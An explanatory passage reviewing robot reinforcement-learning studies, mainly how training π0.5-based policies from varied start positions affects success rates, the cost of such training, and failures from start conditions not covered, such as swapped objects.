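A *curriculum* begins with easy training starts and adds harder ones as the policy improves. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) tried this with π0.5, a pretrained policy that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. They gave it one demonstration of each new task in simulation, then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the actions π0.5 outputs.

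Across ten tasks, this raised the success rate on the usual starts from 33.5% to 91.2%. But the policies were much less reliable when Kowshik and colleagues moved the objects by up to 5, 10 or 20 centimetres and turned them slightly.

For the curriculum, they continued the reinforcement learning with shifts of up to 5 centimetres. Once a policy succeeded more than 60% of the time, they raised the limit to 10 and then 20 centimetres, without further demonstrations. They applied this to two tasks: putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, and putting two coffee pots on a stove. Each cell shows two success rates, the first for shifts of up to 5 centimetres and the second for shifts of up to 10.

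| Training | Soup and sauce | Two coffee pots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 52.7% / 14.0% | 49.3% / 22.7% | 51.0% / 18.3% |
| The same, then the curriculum | 68.7% / 28.7% | 70.0% / 75.3% | 69.3% / 52.0% |
| Imitation of 50 human demonstrations | 94.7% / 68.7% | 84.0% / 76.0% | 89.3% / 72.3% |

The average of 52.0% for the larger shifts combines two very different results. The curriculum nearly matched 50 demonstrations for the coffee pots, but the soup policy still failed 71% of the time. The gain can't be attributed to the gradual order alone, because the curriculum also added training and the comparison doesn't include a policy with the same amount of extra practice from the usual start or from the larger shifts straight away.

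On a third task, putting a bowl in a drawer, however, the policy did better than imitation of 50 human demonstrations. It succeeded 88.7% and 70.0% of the time at the two distances, compared with 59.3% and 45.3% for imitation. Kowshik and colleagues left this task out of the curriculum because its policy already passed the 60% threshold at both distances.

They attribute the demonstrations' usual advantage to broader coverage of states. To check whether the small network was the problem, they trained the larger pretrained policy to imitate 50 successful episodes from the reinforcement-learning policy. The larger policy did even worse from shifted positions, which suggests that the data caused the difference.

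The curriculum clearly reduced the probability of failure, but it left the worst-10% average unchanged because both policies failed far more than 10% of the time. The only cell in the table with a nonzero worst-10% average is imitation of the soup task at 5 centimetres, where a 5.3% failure rate gives 0.47.

The physical robot hands that Feng and colleagues trained with varied starts did better, succeeding in 27 of 30 shifted trials, but 30 trials are too few to show that failures are rare.

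### The cost of more variety

These studies give little evidence that training from varied starts must reduce performance from the usual start. In Overcooked, plain training from varied starts left average performance from the usual start almost unchanged, and in Amidar, random openings improved it. The polychromic policies also beat standard PPO from the usual start in all five gridworld task sets. In a separate test of naming triangles in a hidden network of points, polychromic training gave more varied answers but slightly fewer valid ones. For state entropy, the researchers chose the strongest bonus that reduced normal performance by less than 5%, so the small loss partly reflects that choice.

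The trade-off is clearer when training varies the physics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that training over a wide range of physical models can favour cautious actions that work for all of them but are less precise for any one. It recommends measuring the important dynamics accurately and varying only what remains uncertain. Varied starts should cause less conflict, because a policy can often observe an object's position and adjust, but it can't observe friction directly.

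The extra training is a more consistent drawback. Explore-Go discards its exploration steps, and the polychromic algorithm needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. Resets are harder on a physical robot. Kowshik and colleagues' two-armed robot needed five to six hours and 350 episodes per task, even without the wider curriculum. Running that curriculum on a physical robot would also require a person or another machine to reposition the objects before each episode.

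This problem is much worse when dangerous starts are rare. If one start in 10,000 is dangerous, a million simulated episodes contain about 100 examples, but 350 physical episodes have only a 3.4% chance of containing one. Designers can train on dangerous starts more often than they occur in normal use, but only if they know which starts are dangerous.

### Starts nobody thought to include

Training with more variety in one respect may not prepare a policy for changes in another. Kowshik and colleagues tested five policies that had learned from one demonstration and reinforcement learning, without the curriculum. When they swapped the initial positions of two objects, the average success rate dropped from 88.7% to zero. Changing the objects' colours or textures lowered it only to 82.0%, probably because the pretrained vision system already handled such differences.

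A swap can require the robot to approach from another direction or handle the objects in a different order. Kowshik and colleagues conclude that training from more varied starts can extend a behaviour the policy already has, but can't add one it never tries. Swaps are common in kitchens, but a designer who varied the starts only by small shifts wouldn't see the problem.

*Recovery policies*, which take over when the main policy gets into trouble, have a related problem. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains them from heavily randomized starts, and they succeed with high probability from those starts on two simulated robots. But the robot always starts face up, while a failure of the main policy can leave it face down.

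*SafeExplorer* therefore recommends collecting states in which the main policy is about to fail and testing the recovery policy from them. For a simulated walker, this test predicted how well the two policies would work together, but the recovery policy's return in training did not. The same states could be added to the training starts, but they would still not cover kinds of failure that the main policy hadn't yet encountered.
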